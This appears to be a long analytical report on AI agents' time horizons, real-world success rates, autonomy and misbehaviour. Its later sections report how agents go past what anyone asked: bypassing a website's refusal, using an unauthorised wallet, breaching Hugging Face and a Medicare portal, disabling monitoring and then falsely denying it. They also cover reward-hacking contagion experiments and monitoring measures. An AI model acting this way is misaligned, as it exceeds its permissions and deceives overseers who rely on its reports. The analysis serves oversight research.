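
Agents may still be improving as quickly on messy tasks as on other work, even if they started far behind and reach each milestone later. METR found roughly this pattern when it applied its method to other fields, where the horizons differed greatly but the growth was similarly exponential. Those fields had their own benchmarks, though, so the comparison is better evidence about different subjects than about work that nobody can score.

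The freelance results allow a rough check of METR's trend. On METR's curve for Opus 4.5, each doubling of task length lowers the agent's log-odds of success by about 0.41, so doubling the agent's horizon should raise them by about the same amount on a task of fixed length. Horizons that double every 3.6 months would have doubled about 3.4 times between October 2025 and November 2026, adding 1.4 to the log-odds and raising a 2.5% success rate to a little under 10%. With a curve 50% steeper, the rate would have risen to about 17%. The best agents reached 41.3%, so progress on these projects was, if anything, faster than METR's trend implies.

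There are reasons to be cautious about this. Success on freelance projects may rise faster with a model's ability than success on METR's tasks, as the example with 20 requirements suggests. Some of the gain may also have come from agents no longer handing in broken or half-finished files, which helps clients but has little to do with judgement. The score roughly doubled between the September models and the one released in November, so a trend line through these few results depends heavily on a single model.

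The best rating on METR's evaluation-design task rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it in a year, which also suggests quick progress. But nobody knows how far apart those two ratings are, and going from borderline to reliably useful could be harder. Naam, by contrast, argues from company data that horizons on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

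These findings could all be true. Developers can collect many examples of finished animations and reports and reward a model for matching them, so agents may quickly get better at work that comes with a written brief. It is harder to collect what everyone in an office knows but nobody has written down. If that is the main obstacle, agents could soon win most freelance contracts of the kind in the index but still need an employee to tell them which experiment is worth running.

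## Success rates inside AI companies

Researchers build benchmarks and freelance indexes to test agents. AI companies also have records of the everyday jobs their own staff give to agents, including badly explained ones. OpenAI and Google published some of this data in autumn 2026. At OpenAI, agents working alone finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far fewer than METR's results would suggest.

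### How OpenAI judged its agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers the company's research organisation, where agents were already routine. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every one that people worked. "Researcher" here includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

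OpenAI took a random 2% of conversations from January to July. It used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines other agents' work, to decide whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR times people on many of its tasks.

The results leave out every task whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks had no clear outcome, and agents succeeded at 32 of the other 70. The published success rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Open-ended work is probably over-represented among the excluded tasks, because its outcome is harder to judge.

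Over the previous six months, researchers had also intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The same report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These findings are compatible because an agent that sometimes finishes a three-day task may still fail, or need help, on many half-day tasks.

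### 46% in October

In November OpenAI published a sequel with the same title, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the sequel's main figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The last column below shows the success rates METR's method would predict for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly that of GPT-6 Astra, if its success rate fell with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.5's did.

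| Time a person would need | OpenAI, March | OpenAI, October | METR-style prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 83% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 76% |

The success rate doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, but it was still about 40 percentage points below the prediction.

These are also only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. The Rundown AI's headline, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), omits this qualification, though the article includes it. Researchers presumably keep some work for themselves because they expect an agent to do it badly. In OpenAI's September breakdown, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote, so the 46% figure is weak evidence of how well agents do that kind of work.

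Success rates varied widely by type of job. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Task length could account for some of this difference. Agents' general strength at coding doesn't explain it, because the job with the lower success rate is a coding job. Inference code has to be fast as well as correct, and it has to work with a company's existing systems, so general programming knowledge may not help much.

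Some researchers also complained about the quality of the agents' code. METR found the same problem when it reviewed code that had passed its tests, so a "success" in OpenAI's data may still need more work.

Google's October model card for Gemini 4 Argon has comparable data from inside Google. From this data, the futurist Ramez Naam calculates that agents there reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is about twelve minutes. Because the two figures are similar, the low numbers are less likely to be due to something unusual about OpenAI's staff or models. They could still reflect a flaw in the method, since Google may have measured success in a similar way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that people remain involved.

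### Naam's argument

Naam, who is also a science-fiction novelist, is known for predicting the boom in solar power early. He had already taken the sceptic's side in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), a September essay about AI that improves itself. In November Naam used the company data to attack the charts that many forecasts rely on. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. METR's chart shows performance on benchmarks. These favour tasks that a program can mark as a success or a failure, so they leave out much of the mess of real work, even in software.
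2. Influential forecasts depend on this kind of measurement. They include *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI soon overtakes people, and extrapolations that use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to extend METR's chart.
3. The data from OpenAI and Google comes from real work, and the 80% horizons it implies are far shorter.
4. When Naam matches the models, the horizons he gets from the ECI are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For *AI 2027* the ratios are 111 and 114.
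5. The gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.
6. The charts are therefore badly wrong about what agents can do now and about how fast they are improving.

Naam acknowledges that METR would accept the first premise, and he doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. His argument depends mostly on the fourth and fifth premises, because everyone already expected *some* gap between benchmarks and work.

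### From an index score to hours

Naam uses horizons converted from ECI scores. Such conversions rely on models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon. Among these models, the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with the score, and the horizon doubles about every four ECI points. A line fitted to them gives an estimated horizon for a model that has only a score.

The conversion Naam uses gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. He reports that this is 133 times the internal figure for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, so the internal figures are about 12 minutes and nine minutes.

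The ratio of 33 is a fairer test of whether benchmarks mislead than the ratio of 133, because it compares estimates for the same models. Comparing the same models also weakens a reply that Naam considers, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. In any case, Claude Fable 5.2's lead of five ECI points over GPT-6 Astra would correspond to little more than one doubling.

Error in converting the ECI into hours probably explains part of the gap, but it can't plausibly explain all of it. METR's own results suggest an 80% horizon nearer ten hours than the 27 implied by the ECI. If the conversion exaggerates the matched estimates by as much, the ratio of 33 falls to about 12. To explain the whole gap, the conversion would have to be off by a factor of 33, which is five doublings, or about 21 ECI points. That is roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, which Epoch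 AI scores at 147, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169.

The internal 80% horizon of 12 minutes is also roughly right, at least as a description of OpenAI's results. The October success rates are enough for an independent estimate:

1. On a logarithmic scale, the middles of the two bands are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart.
2. Success rates of 46% and 35% are log-odds of −0.16 and −0.62, so agents lose about 0.46 logits per doubling.
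3. Their success rate would reach 50% a third of a doubling below 2.8 hours, at about 2.2 hours.
4. It would reach 80% three doublings below that, at about 16 minutes.

This calculation extrapolates a long way from two numbers, but its result is close to Naam's estimate. It also shows how much his ratios depend on using an 80% success rate. At 50%, the comparison is between 40 hours and 2.2 hours, which is still a very large gap of about 18 times.

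### Is the gap widening?

A large gap would matter less if it stayed the same size. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argued in 2025 that the trend would still point to agents doing days or weeks of software work within a decade even if the absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, even a constant factor of 33 would delay each milestone by only a year and a half. But if real-work horizons are growing more slowly, the delay gets longer with every doubling, so Naam's fifth premise matters more than his fourth.

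The evidence for Naam's claim is mixed. Repeating the calculation above for March gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. The horizon would then have grown by only about a quarter in seven months, while METR's trend implies that horizons nearly quadrupled, which supports Naam. But the success rates themselves rose more than METR's trend implies. With the slope for Opus 4.5, the trend would have raised success on the two-to-four-hour tasks from 23% to about 40%, and on the longer ones from 13% to about 25%. The October rates were 46% and 35%.

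Both results come from the same four numbers. Agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve and slowed the growth of its 80% point, even as the success rates rose quickly. The success rates are better evidence than the 80% point, which here falls at a task length far shorter than any in either band. Naam's figures cover June to October, a shorter period in which a few noisy months could have a large effect. On tasks of a few hours, at least, OpenAI's agents seem to have kept up with METR's trend.

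### Moving targets

People give agents harder work as the agents improve, so success rates rise more slowly than the agents' abilities. OpenAI warns that its researchers have been delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Users outside the company are also delegating longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

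OpenAI's bands partly correct for this, since a twelve-hour task doesn't affect the two-to-four-hour rate, but they can't correct for changes in the mix of tasks within a band. Suppose researchers delegated only two kinds of three-hour job, monitoring training runs and writing inference code, and agents succeeded at 79% and 25% of them, respectively. If monitoring fell from four fifths of the jobs to half, the overall success rate would drop from 68% to 52% even if the agents stayed the same.

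This reply is a good argument against the claim that the gap is widening. It is a much less convincing explanation for a 33-fold gap, because researchers presumably chose tasks they thought an agent had some chance of finishing.

### Whose three hours?

A three-hour task in METR's data takes a newcomer three hours. A three-hour task in OpenAI's is estimated to take a person three hours, and if that estimate assumes someone who knows the company's systems, the two measures are very different. METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own maintainers. Multiplying the internal 50% horizon of 2.2 hours by that ratio gives 11 to 40 hours, and the upper end would completely close the gap at 50%.

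That makes familiarity one of the strongest explanations, but the evidence for it is limited. METR's ratio comes from only five issues, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell what sort of person the estimates refer to.

The time estimates could also be too high, which would weaken this reply. Mantell and Stewart describe an Epoch AI study in which language models estimated how long contributions to the public Codex code would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the models estimated that 8% of contributors' days contained more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. AI help is an obvious explanation for the rise, but overestimates of human time would also produce such days. If OpenAI's estimates are too high in the same way, the internal horizons are even shorter than they appear.

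Random errors in time estimates also shorten an 80% horizon. A batch of tasks labelled "12 minutes" will include some that really take an hour, and failures on those lower the success rate for the whole batch. Cotra points out that METR has this problem mainly with its longest tasks. OpenAI, however, relies on estimates for tasks of every length.

### Impossible and half-explained tasks

The internal 80% horizon is suspiciously short. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes on METR's tasks. The agents OpenAI's researchers used in late 2026 are unlikely to have been less able than that model, so something other than ability probably caused many of the failures on short tasks.

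One possible explanation is that nobody could have done these tasks. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there, or to speed up a program that already runs as fast as the hardware allows. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but a company's records include whatever people typed. If 20% of the tasks in those records were impossible, that would rule out an 80% horizon, just as a few broken tasks would rule out a 99% horizon on METR's suite.

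Smaller shares have a surprisingly large effect. This table again uses the slope of Opus 4.5's curve, and assumes that the same share of tasks is impossible at every length:

| Share of impossible tasks | Success needed on the rest to reach 80% overall | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 89% | 3 |
| 15% | 94% | 10 |
| 18% | 98% | about 50 |

A steeper curve would reduce these factors. If it were 50% steeper, the horizon would shrink about fivefold with 15% of the tasks impossible and about thirteenfold with 18%. Naam's ratio of 33 would still be possible if between a seventh and a fifth of the tasks were impossible, which doesn't seem outlandish for research.

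Impossible tasks could also widen the gap. If their share rose from 10% to 15% as researchers became more ambitious, the measured 80% horizon would be about a third of what it would otherwise have been. That would cancel most of the growth METR's trend predicts over seven months.

Impossible tasks can't explain much of the gap at a 50% success rate, however. Even if 18% of tasks were impossible, that would only cut the 50% horizon by about half, and the gap is a factor of 18.

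Badly specified tasks are a better explanation, because OpenAI's main figures count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. METR writes down everything the agent needs before a run starts. A researcher at work may type one line, look at the first attempt and then mention a requirement she forgot. If more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October involved an intervention, as in September, the 35% that agents finished alone would be less than half of the successes, and the total success rate would be above 70%, not far from the 76% that METR's method predicts.

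That comparison makes the agents look better than it should, because some interventions must have rescued an agent that was about to fail, and METR's agents get no such help. The two OpenAI reports also cover different months and may not count interventions the same way. Still, the comparison suggests that a large part of the gap reflects whether a person is available to step in, rather than whether the agent succeeds or fails.

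### How much the replies explain

Impossible tasks could account for most of the gap at an 80% success rate, and a difference in whose hours are counted could do the same at 50%. Missing instructions could widen the gap at both rates. The drift towards harder tasks mainly affects the trend, and errors in converting the ECI could contribute perhaps a factor of three. Together these are more than enough to produce a ratio of 33, even if agents were just as good at real work as at METR's tasks.

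They almost certainly aren't, given how badly agents did on Epoch's office tasks and METR's judgement tasks. Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can delegate without supervision. When a manager at OpenAI delegated a three-hour task in October, the agent had a slightly less than even chance of finishing it without the manager stepping in, whatever the reason for the failures. Naam's stronger claim, that the charts are also wrong about the pace of improvement, rests on the 80% horizon, where a small change in the share of hopeless requests can hide a large change in the agents' abilities.

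A company could test most of these explanations by timing human colleagues on a random sample of the delegated tasks, with the same instructions and no chance to ask questions. If people also failed at 15% of the twelve-minute tasks, the short horizon would reflect the requests more than the agents. If they finished nearly all of those tasks, Naam's case would be much stronger.

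## How much freedom agents are given, and what they do with it

OpenAI's researchers often stepped in to help their agents, but people can also leave an agent alone. They decide how much autonomy to give it, so the same model may need approval for every command in one office and run unattended overnight in another. People have been giving agents more freedom, but some agents have used it in ways nobody wanted, which gives people a reason to limit it.

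### Forty-five seconds, or forty-five minutes

The most detailed usage data is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions with Claude Code and agents that Anthropic's customers built. It measures how long Claude Code works in one "turn", which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

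The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew much longer. In autumn 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January that threshold had passed 45 minutes. It then fell slightly. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

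The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic infers that current models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Its own staff's records also support this inference. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

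Anthropic also contrasts its longest turns, then about 42 minutes, with METR's five-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. It warns that the two aren't directly comparable, but still takes them to suggest that people give models less freedom than they can handle. The comparison is weak support for that conclusion, because METR measures tasks by how long they take people. Agents usually work several times faster, so one could complete a five-hour task in a 42-minute turn.

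Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who have had around ten sessions. Users who let the agent run have to watch for trouble and interrupt it, which those who approve every step rarely need to do. Experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks, which would need more correction however they were supervised.

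Customers' own agents show a similar pattern. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones, where approving each step takes too long. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

Claude also limits its own freedom. On complex tasks, it stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. People most often interrupt to supply missing technical context or a correction. A lack of context also hurts agents' performance on office work.

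Almost half of the actions by customers' agents were in software engineering, where users can test the result before they rely on it. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so trust could grow more slowly.

Later figures show heavier use, though they give less information about supervision. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. At OpenAI, the number of Codex users delegating very long tasks rose steeply in the first half of 2026. Products also make it easier to leave agents unattended. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists features of Claude Code and Codex for running agents in the background or on a schedule. With the most autonomy, an agent works through a queue of jobs and a person steps in only when something fails, which Osmani calls "management by exception".

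### What an hour of agent time is worth

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how long three agents worked on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to automated research. With no time limit, the median run lasted 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's median run lasted only ten minutes, even though Astra can finish tasks that take a person a working week. The median depends on the mix of tasks, and nearly a quarter of these were exam questions. It also depends on how fast the company's computers run the model. A faster chip would shorten every run without changing the time horizon.

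The agents were poor at predicting how long they would run. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, and most forecasts were too high (83% of Sol's, 66% of Astra's and 63% of Fable's). Sol's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 3.8. Fable's were the most accurate, but were still typically off by a factor of 2.6. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their work will take.

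In another experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the agents how long to work. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable only about twice as long. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested.

Although Astra was punctual, its score improved with the longest request on only 23% of tasks. Of 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it went back over earlier work in 74 and slept after apparently finishing in 14. A user who asked for an hour of work might get ten minutes of it and a pause. Sleeping until the time is up does no harm, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko don't treat it as an attempt to evade monitoring. Still, it satisfies the wording of an instruction without achieving what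 the user wanted, and agents with more access have done the same thing with much worse consequences.

### Past what anyone asked

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, without a person directing them to. OpenAI then began publishing reports of misbehaviour by its agents. It released the first batch under a new disclosure framework in September (Forlini 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October it had disclosed 19 cases (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI often did not discover or disclose them until months later.

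In several cases, an agent had a legitimate task and met an obstacle. One agent, which OpenAI described as "highly persistent", wanted data from a government website. When the site refused its request, the agent got around the restriction and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In its written reasoning, the agent had questioned several times whether this was ethical. Another agent needed to make a payment for a task and used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". A human employee might have been just as keen to finish, but most would have stopped to ask when a request was refused or before using somebody else's wallet.

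The best-known case after Hugging Face is in Australia. In June, an OpenAI agent reached both public and non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The government didn't believe the agent had seen any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Emails and texts later showed delays within the government as well (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The harm seems to have been small, but the news came out three months after the event, and supervising agents by exception doesn't work if nobody notices the exceptions.

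In other cases, agents read a routine instruction as permission to do something quite different. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two such cases from October. One agent had been told not to send any messages while it searched old ones in Slack, a workplace chat program. Later, while repairing a testing system, it took that instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. The second agent was moving a program and had a reference version to match, so it removed the program's monitoring, then told the user that it hadn't.

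Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, and hadn't determined whether those agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring.

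The false denial is harder to explain as zeal. It may not have been a deliberate lie, since an agent can lose details of its earlier work when it summarises a long session. Either way, the user's main source of information about the job is wrong. The September reports also included models that hid their mistakes (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents*). In another October case, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

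Faulty grading may help cause such behaviour as well as hide it. When the agent took the hospital data, the model grading its work didn't consistently treat this as a problem, and marked some of its answers correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, argues that cheating becomes more likely when a scoring program misses it and rewards the result. This is the same kind of reward hacking that could teach an agent to edit a failing test, but the agent now has internet access.

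Anthropic reported breaches similar to OpenAI's in July, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, excluding tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and 25 of them involve both overreach and deception. Many of the cases come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. METR relied mostly on public reports, so a company that investigates thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't.

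### When agents copy each other

An agent that rarely cheats alone may start cheating once it sees another agent get away with it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid recorded his plans for each experiment before collecting the data. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

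In teams, each agent could open a record of what its teammates had submitted in the previous round, with passing code labelled as accepted. These are some of the main results, from several different experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat, after an AI reviewer had checked the team's work | 34% |

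Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission, and the evidence for it is good. When he told single agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's work, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't told this. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

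But the copying rate was still high, at 68%, even when an audit had thrown out the cheat. Permission also can't explain the last row of the table, where the reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. The record also shows agents how to pass the faulty test. Honest code always failed it, so the cheat was the only example of code that passed. Both explanations are probably right, and the second means that catching a cheat isn't enough if other agents can still read it.

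Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled as accepted. He planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This difference is weaker evidence of copying than the team experiments, because Vaid chose only the first cheater in each network, and neighbours could have cheated for a shared reason, such as working on a problem where cheating was easy. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

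Cheating did carry over in a smaller experiment, in which Vaid gave agents a second problem and cleared the record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with nothing to copy. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so starting with a new context window seems to remove most of the effect.

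Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings helped much less once the cheat was accepted into the record, and 82% of agents then cheated despite them.

These percentages show that a safety test of one agent working alone can give a very misleading picture of how the same model behaves in a team. This matters now because companies already run jobs with hundreds of sub-agents. But an employer can't use the percentages to predict how often a team of agents will cheat, because every task was a programming problem that an agent couldn't pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

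One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. Being an Anthropic model doesn't fully explain the result, because an earlier study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Will training fix it?

On an optimistic reading, these are all defects that developers will find and remove. Opus 5.5 shows that a very capable model can decline to copy a cheat. If agents learn to cheat from bad graders, better graders should prevent it, and OpenAI says it has improved its grading since the incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, quotes the company's July account of a model built for very long runs, which behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, retrained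 the model and then restored access.

On the pessimistic reading, the problem grows as tasks get longer and people supervise less. The same July account also supports this reading. OpenAI explained that earlier models were less persistent and, when they couldn't find a way out of their sealed test environment, gave up on that part of the task. Persistence also makes an agent useful on a week-long job. Mowshowitz objects that a model that looks for an escape and fails has the same fault as one that succeeds. If he is right, some older models had clean records only because they weren't good enough at breaking rules.

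Misbehaviour may also become harder to detect. Developers often look for it in a model's written reasoning, as OpenAI did with the wallet and the hospital data. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. If developers fix the failures they can see, the number of reports would fall, which would look like progress even if other failures continued unnoticed.

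The two readings can both be right, because training can reduce misbehaviour per step while longer jobs increase it per job. Suppose an agent does something seriously unwanted at random, on average once in every 10,000 steps. The chance of at least one incident is about 1% in a job of 100 steps, 10% in a job of 1,000 and 63% in a job of 10,000. If the length of delegated jobs followed METR's trend and doubled every 3.6 months, developers would have to cut the rate per step about tenfold a year to keep the risk per job the same.

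Real incidents cluster around obstacles, such as a refused request or a broken test, rather than occurring at random. A better agent may meet fewer obstacles because it solves more problems legitimately, but it may also be given harder jobs that have more of them. The published cases aren't enough to determine which effect is larger.

### Nineteen cases out of how many?

The nineteen incidents don't show how reliable OpenAI's agents are, because the total number of tasks is missing. Nineteen incidents in a thousand tasks would make the agents unusable for serious work, while nineteen in a hundred million would make them more dependable than most employees. Most of the cases are from May and June, but that doesn't establish a trend, because OpenAI found many of them while looking back after the Hugging Face attack, and the peak may partly reflect where it looked.

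Larger counts have the same weakness. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* summarises a study that found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour in more than 180,000 transcripts that users had shared on the social network X. That is about 0.4% of the transcripts, but it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because people are much more likely to post a conversation in which something strange happened. OpenAI's internal monitoring comes closer to measuring that. It has covered tens of millions of agent interactions, and misbehaviour tended to appear in long sessions with many tools, according to AI News. This fits the pessimistic reading, although long sessions would have more incidents even if the risk per step stayed the same.

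To decide between the readings, a developer would have to publish incidents per task and per step for successive models, grouped by the length of the task and by what the agent was allowed to do without approval. It would also have to use the same monitor throughout and plant known violations to estimate how many the monitor misses. The optimists would be right if the rate per step fell faster than tasks lengthened, and wrong if it stayed flat or rose for tasks of the same length and with the same permissions.

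Such a study would have to be large. The 84 clean results for Opus 5.5 are compatible with a true cheating rate of up to 3.5%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that serious incidents happen in fewer than one task in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 tasks without one. Comparing two models would take even more tasks. If one model had two incidents per 10,000 tasks and the other had one, 100,000 tasks each would produce about 20 incidents and 10, and that difference could still be due to chance. Only the AI companies and their biggest customers have that many tasks to examine.

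They aren't obliged to publish the results. OpenAI's disclosures are voluntary, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events.

### The price of a false report

Without good estimates of how often agents misbehave, people set limits according to the worst thing an agent might do. OpenAI has stopped models from using the live internet during training and evaluation. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused training of Astra for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system for customers that can stop a conversation when it detects a possible problem, but warns that the system can miss problems and advises keeping human approval for consequential actions.

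Monitoring also has to cover an agent's full sequence of actions, because each step in a break-in may look harmless by itself. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it had added this kind of monitoring, and Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that it should be standard.

False reports probably limit autonomy more than ordinary failures do. An agent that fails on half its tasks but reports each failure can still save its user time, because the user knows which tasks to redo. If it sometimes reports success when it has failed, the user has to check every task. The experienced users in Anthropic's data had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening, which only works if what the agent shows them is accurate.

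This is a good reason to think that part of Anthropic's "overhang" is ordinary caution. Success rates alone don't show how much freedom an agent should have, and users who give agents less freedom may have judged the risks correctly.

The damage an agent can do depends less on how long it works than on what it can access. An agent can safely work for a week on a copy of a company's code, with no internet connection, if someone reviews the result, but with the password to a live database it could do lasting damage in a minute. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of its customers' agent actions to be irreversible, so requiring a person to approve only those would interrupt an agent about once every 125 actions. The scaffold would have to enforce this rule, because an agent that mistakes an instruction about chat messages for permission to silence security alerts can't be trusted to decide which actions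 need approval.

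## Whether agents are speeding up AI research

AI companies use agents to build the next generation of agents. If agents help produce a better model sooner, that model may speed up the next one even more, and forecasts that extend METR's trend at its past pace will be too slow. Ten doublings of the time horizon take three years at a fixed doubling time of 3.6 months, but they would take just under two years if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

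The evidence seems to conflict. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. But when other researchers gave agents whole research problems to solve alone, the agents failed.

### Ten times faster at what?

Suppose an experiment takes a researcher ten days: four to write the code, two to plan it and interpret the results, and four waiting for the computers to run it. An agent that writes the code ten times faster cuts the total to 6.4 days. The researcher gains more if she starts other experiments during the wait. Each experiment now needs 2.4 days of her attention instead of six, so she can run 2.5 times as many, but that also takes 2.5 times as much computing power. If the company's chips are already busy, the extra experiments wait in a queue, and the company doesn't finish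 its next model any sooner.

In this example, a task gets ten times faster, a person becomes 2.5 times as productive, and the company may not speed up at all. Much of the confusion about whether AI research is speeding up comes from mistaking one of these measures for another.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times faster with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Some of the extra work was presumably on tasks that nobody would have bothered with before.

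*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a stricter definition of a productivity gain. A company's AI provides a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if the company would be equally happy for its technical staff to lose all their AI tools but do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain from an earlier model, but Redwood thought it very unlikely that their gain was that large by this definition.

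### Nineteen per cent slower

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 trial, METR (2025) randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for when working on their own projects. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers thought it was making them faster. They already knew their code well, which probably left the AI less to contribute.

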